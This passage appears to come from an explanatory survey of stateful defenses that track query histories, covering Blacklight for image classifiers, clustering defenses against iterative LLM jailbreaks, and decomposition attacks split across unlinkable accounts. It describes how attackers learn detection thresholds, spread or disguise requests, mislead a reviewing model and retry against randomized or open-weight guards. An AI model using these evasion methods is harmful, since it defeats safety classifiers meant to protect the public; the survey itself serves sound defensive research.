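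Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. It detected four of the attacks within two to seven queries and the Boundary Attack within 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, between 78 and 100 per cent of attacks succeeded against the earlier defense if the attacker continued from new accounts. Blacklight clears its memory every day, but an attacker who waited for the next reset after each rejection would have needed about three years.

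### The detector has a boundary too

A similarity threshold is itself a decision boundary, and an attacker can learn something about it from every rejection. Feng and colleagues used this to defeat four stateful defenses, including Blacklight and the 2019 defense. In their method, the attacker first uses rejections to learn how different two queries must be for the defense to accept both. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with queries that are just different enough, and replaces any that the defense still rejects.

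Against Blacklight, the best attack's success rate rose from 0 to at least 99 per cent on each of three image collections. The best attacks that used only labels succeeded 93 to 98 per cent of the time. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per picture. Blacklight rejects queries without banning anyone, so the attacker faced no other penalty for a rejection.

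Banning accounts did not stop these attackers either. Newer attacks needed so few queries that two or three accounts were enough to defeat the 2019 defense. Those attacks succeeded if they produced any wrong label, whereas the original tests required a particular one. A newer attack that met this stricter requirement took 18 accounts, still far fewer than the 97 in the original tests.

Feng and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold for Blacklight, which raised the share of ordinary pictures rejected from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, but every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing single queries is the underlying mistake, because harmless pictures can be unexpectedly similar and attackers can stay just beyond the threshold. It proposes judging whole sequences instead.

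*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) detects attacks in two steps. The first looks for groups of similar images, using secret random rounding to make the similarity threshold hard to learn. The second checks whether the classifier's scores for a group are correlated over time, as they are when an attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but their scores should not be correlated in this way.

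Lee and colleagues' test traffic included many camera frames. Blacklight's false positive rate averaged 31 per cent on one image collection and 42 per cent on the other, compared with 0 and 6 per cent for their method. When they adjusted Blacklight to avoid false alarms, it caught only about 54 to 67 per cent of the attack queries, while their method caught nearly all. Their method also withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, because queries different enough to escape detection were too distorted to be useful. Randomness is better used in the detector than in the verdict, since a repeated query then gives the detector more evidence instead of giving the attacker another chance.

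### Grouping requests to a language model

Text is harder to compare than pictures, because an attacker can reword a request completely and many honest people ask similar questions. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense that groups requests by meaning. The attackers saw only whether each request passed and could spread their requests over any number of accounts. The defender saw all the requests but not who had sent them.

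An ordinary classifier first judges each request alone. The system also adds the request to the group of earlier ones closest to it in meaning. Once a group contains five different requests, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether they look like an attack when taken together. If so, the system blocks every later request in that group.

The test used 35 harmful requests that are hard to get past a classifier. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the method that had defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, succeeded on 77 per cent of them against the ordinary classifier and on none against the stateful defense. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the attack, fell from 80 to 9 per cent. The defense also worked against an attack that sent many independent versions without learning from the verdicts, reducing its success rate from 60 to 11 per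 cent.

Attackers who knew the general design did much better. Some kept their requests too dissimilar to form large groups and succeeded on 97 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests. Others misled the second model about what the groups contained and succeeded on all the harmful requests. The first approach still worked at least 89 per cent of the time when the attacker had to guess how the defense measured similarity.

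The defense also blocked 3.5 per cent of harmless requests, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier alone. Attackers could increase that share by getting popular harmless topics blocked. With only 250 requests, 0.1 per cent of all traffic, they raised it by 5.2 percentage points.

Sabolić and colleagues still consider stateful defenses promising. They want defenders to test three things before relying on one: whether it groups an attacker's requests together, recognises those groups as attacks, and avoids blocking too many honest users. They add that the operator could make the second model stronger, since it runs much less often than the first.

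The defense counts only different requests towards the five, so exact repeats never trigger a review. This makes sense with a fixed classifier, which gives the same verdict every time for the same text. With a random classifier, an attacker could resend the same text until it passed. To prevent this, the operator would have to either count repeats or store the first verdict and reuse it, and reusing it would make the guard deterministic for repeated text.

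### Attackers the service cannot link

An attacker can also split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, request them from separate accounts and combine the answers elsewhere. Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), using 91 programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. The tasks needed 365 pieces, about four each. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defense was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic.

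Two defenses looked strong in a test of whether the benchmark could recognise a good defense. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the defenses stayed within the limits. On each retry, the attacker sent another version of the blocked request.

| Defense | One attempt per piece | Two attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for word patterns | 8.75% | 98.75% | 100% |
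| Record of which known pieces the service has supplied | 0% | 98.88% | 100% |

A single retry therefore removed almost all of the protection. The main test was harder for the defenses, and even the best one within the limits let 97.6 per cent of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

Retries have such a large effect because the attacker needs every piece. If each of four pieces passes half the time, an attacker with one try per piece completes the task about 6 per cent of the time. With five tries per piece, the attacker completes it 88 per cent of the time.

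Sun and colleagues also proved that better analysis of the requests can't fully solve the problem. If three accounts each request one piece, the service receives the same traffic whether they belong to three strangers or one attacker. The defender does better when honest users keep stable accounts and attackers use new ones. An ideal defense could then stop every one-attempt attack within the 1 per cent limit, but 37 per cent of attacks would succeed with two attempts and 92 per cent with sixteen.

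They recommend that defenders learn more about who is sending queries, or make new identities and retries expensive. Their suggestions include reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and credentials that verify facts about users without identifying them. Operators can also restrict what people can do with the answers, for example by running code only in a closed environment. Sun and colleagues add that anyone who claims a stateful defense works should report what new identities and retries cost the attacker.

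### What limits cost ordinary users

These measures somewhat reduce honest users' privacy and access. Verified accounts exclude people without the right documents or payment card, and people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Stateful detection requires the operator to keep a record of what users send. For pictures, the record can be a set of hashes that reveals little. For text, the system described by Sabolić and colleagues uses a second model to read requests from many users side by side. They also tested a version in which that model reads only summaries. That version stopped the unmodified Boundary Point attack, but attackers who spread their requests out succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

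Honest users can also be banned by mistake. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless requests and the operator bans any account after five blocks. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 0.02 per cent chance of being banned, or about 170 in a million. A company whose software sends 10,000 has a 56 per cent chance. A security researcher whose work resembles an attack, and who has 1 per cent of requests wrongly blocked, faces the same risk after 500 requests. Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries instead of banning accounts partly because a wrongly rejected query does less harm than a wrongful ban.

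A limit that resets every day or week is fairer to heavy users but gives patient attackers new tries. Limits on retries also remove one advantage of a random guard, which is that honest users can resend a wrongly blocked question and probably get an answer.

### Why open-weight models escape

None of these limits apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer can't count queries, close an account or compare requests, because the requests never reach its servers. Chen and colleagues say their defense doesn't work once an attacker has the model's weights, since the defender can't see what the attacker computes.

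The same problem affects a hosted service whose guard is an open-weight model, because an attacker can use a private copy to find an attack and then send the service a single query. If the guard is randomized, the attacker can also run each candidate through the copy thousands of times and choose one that almost always passes.
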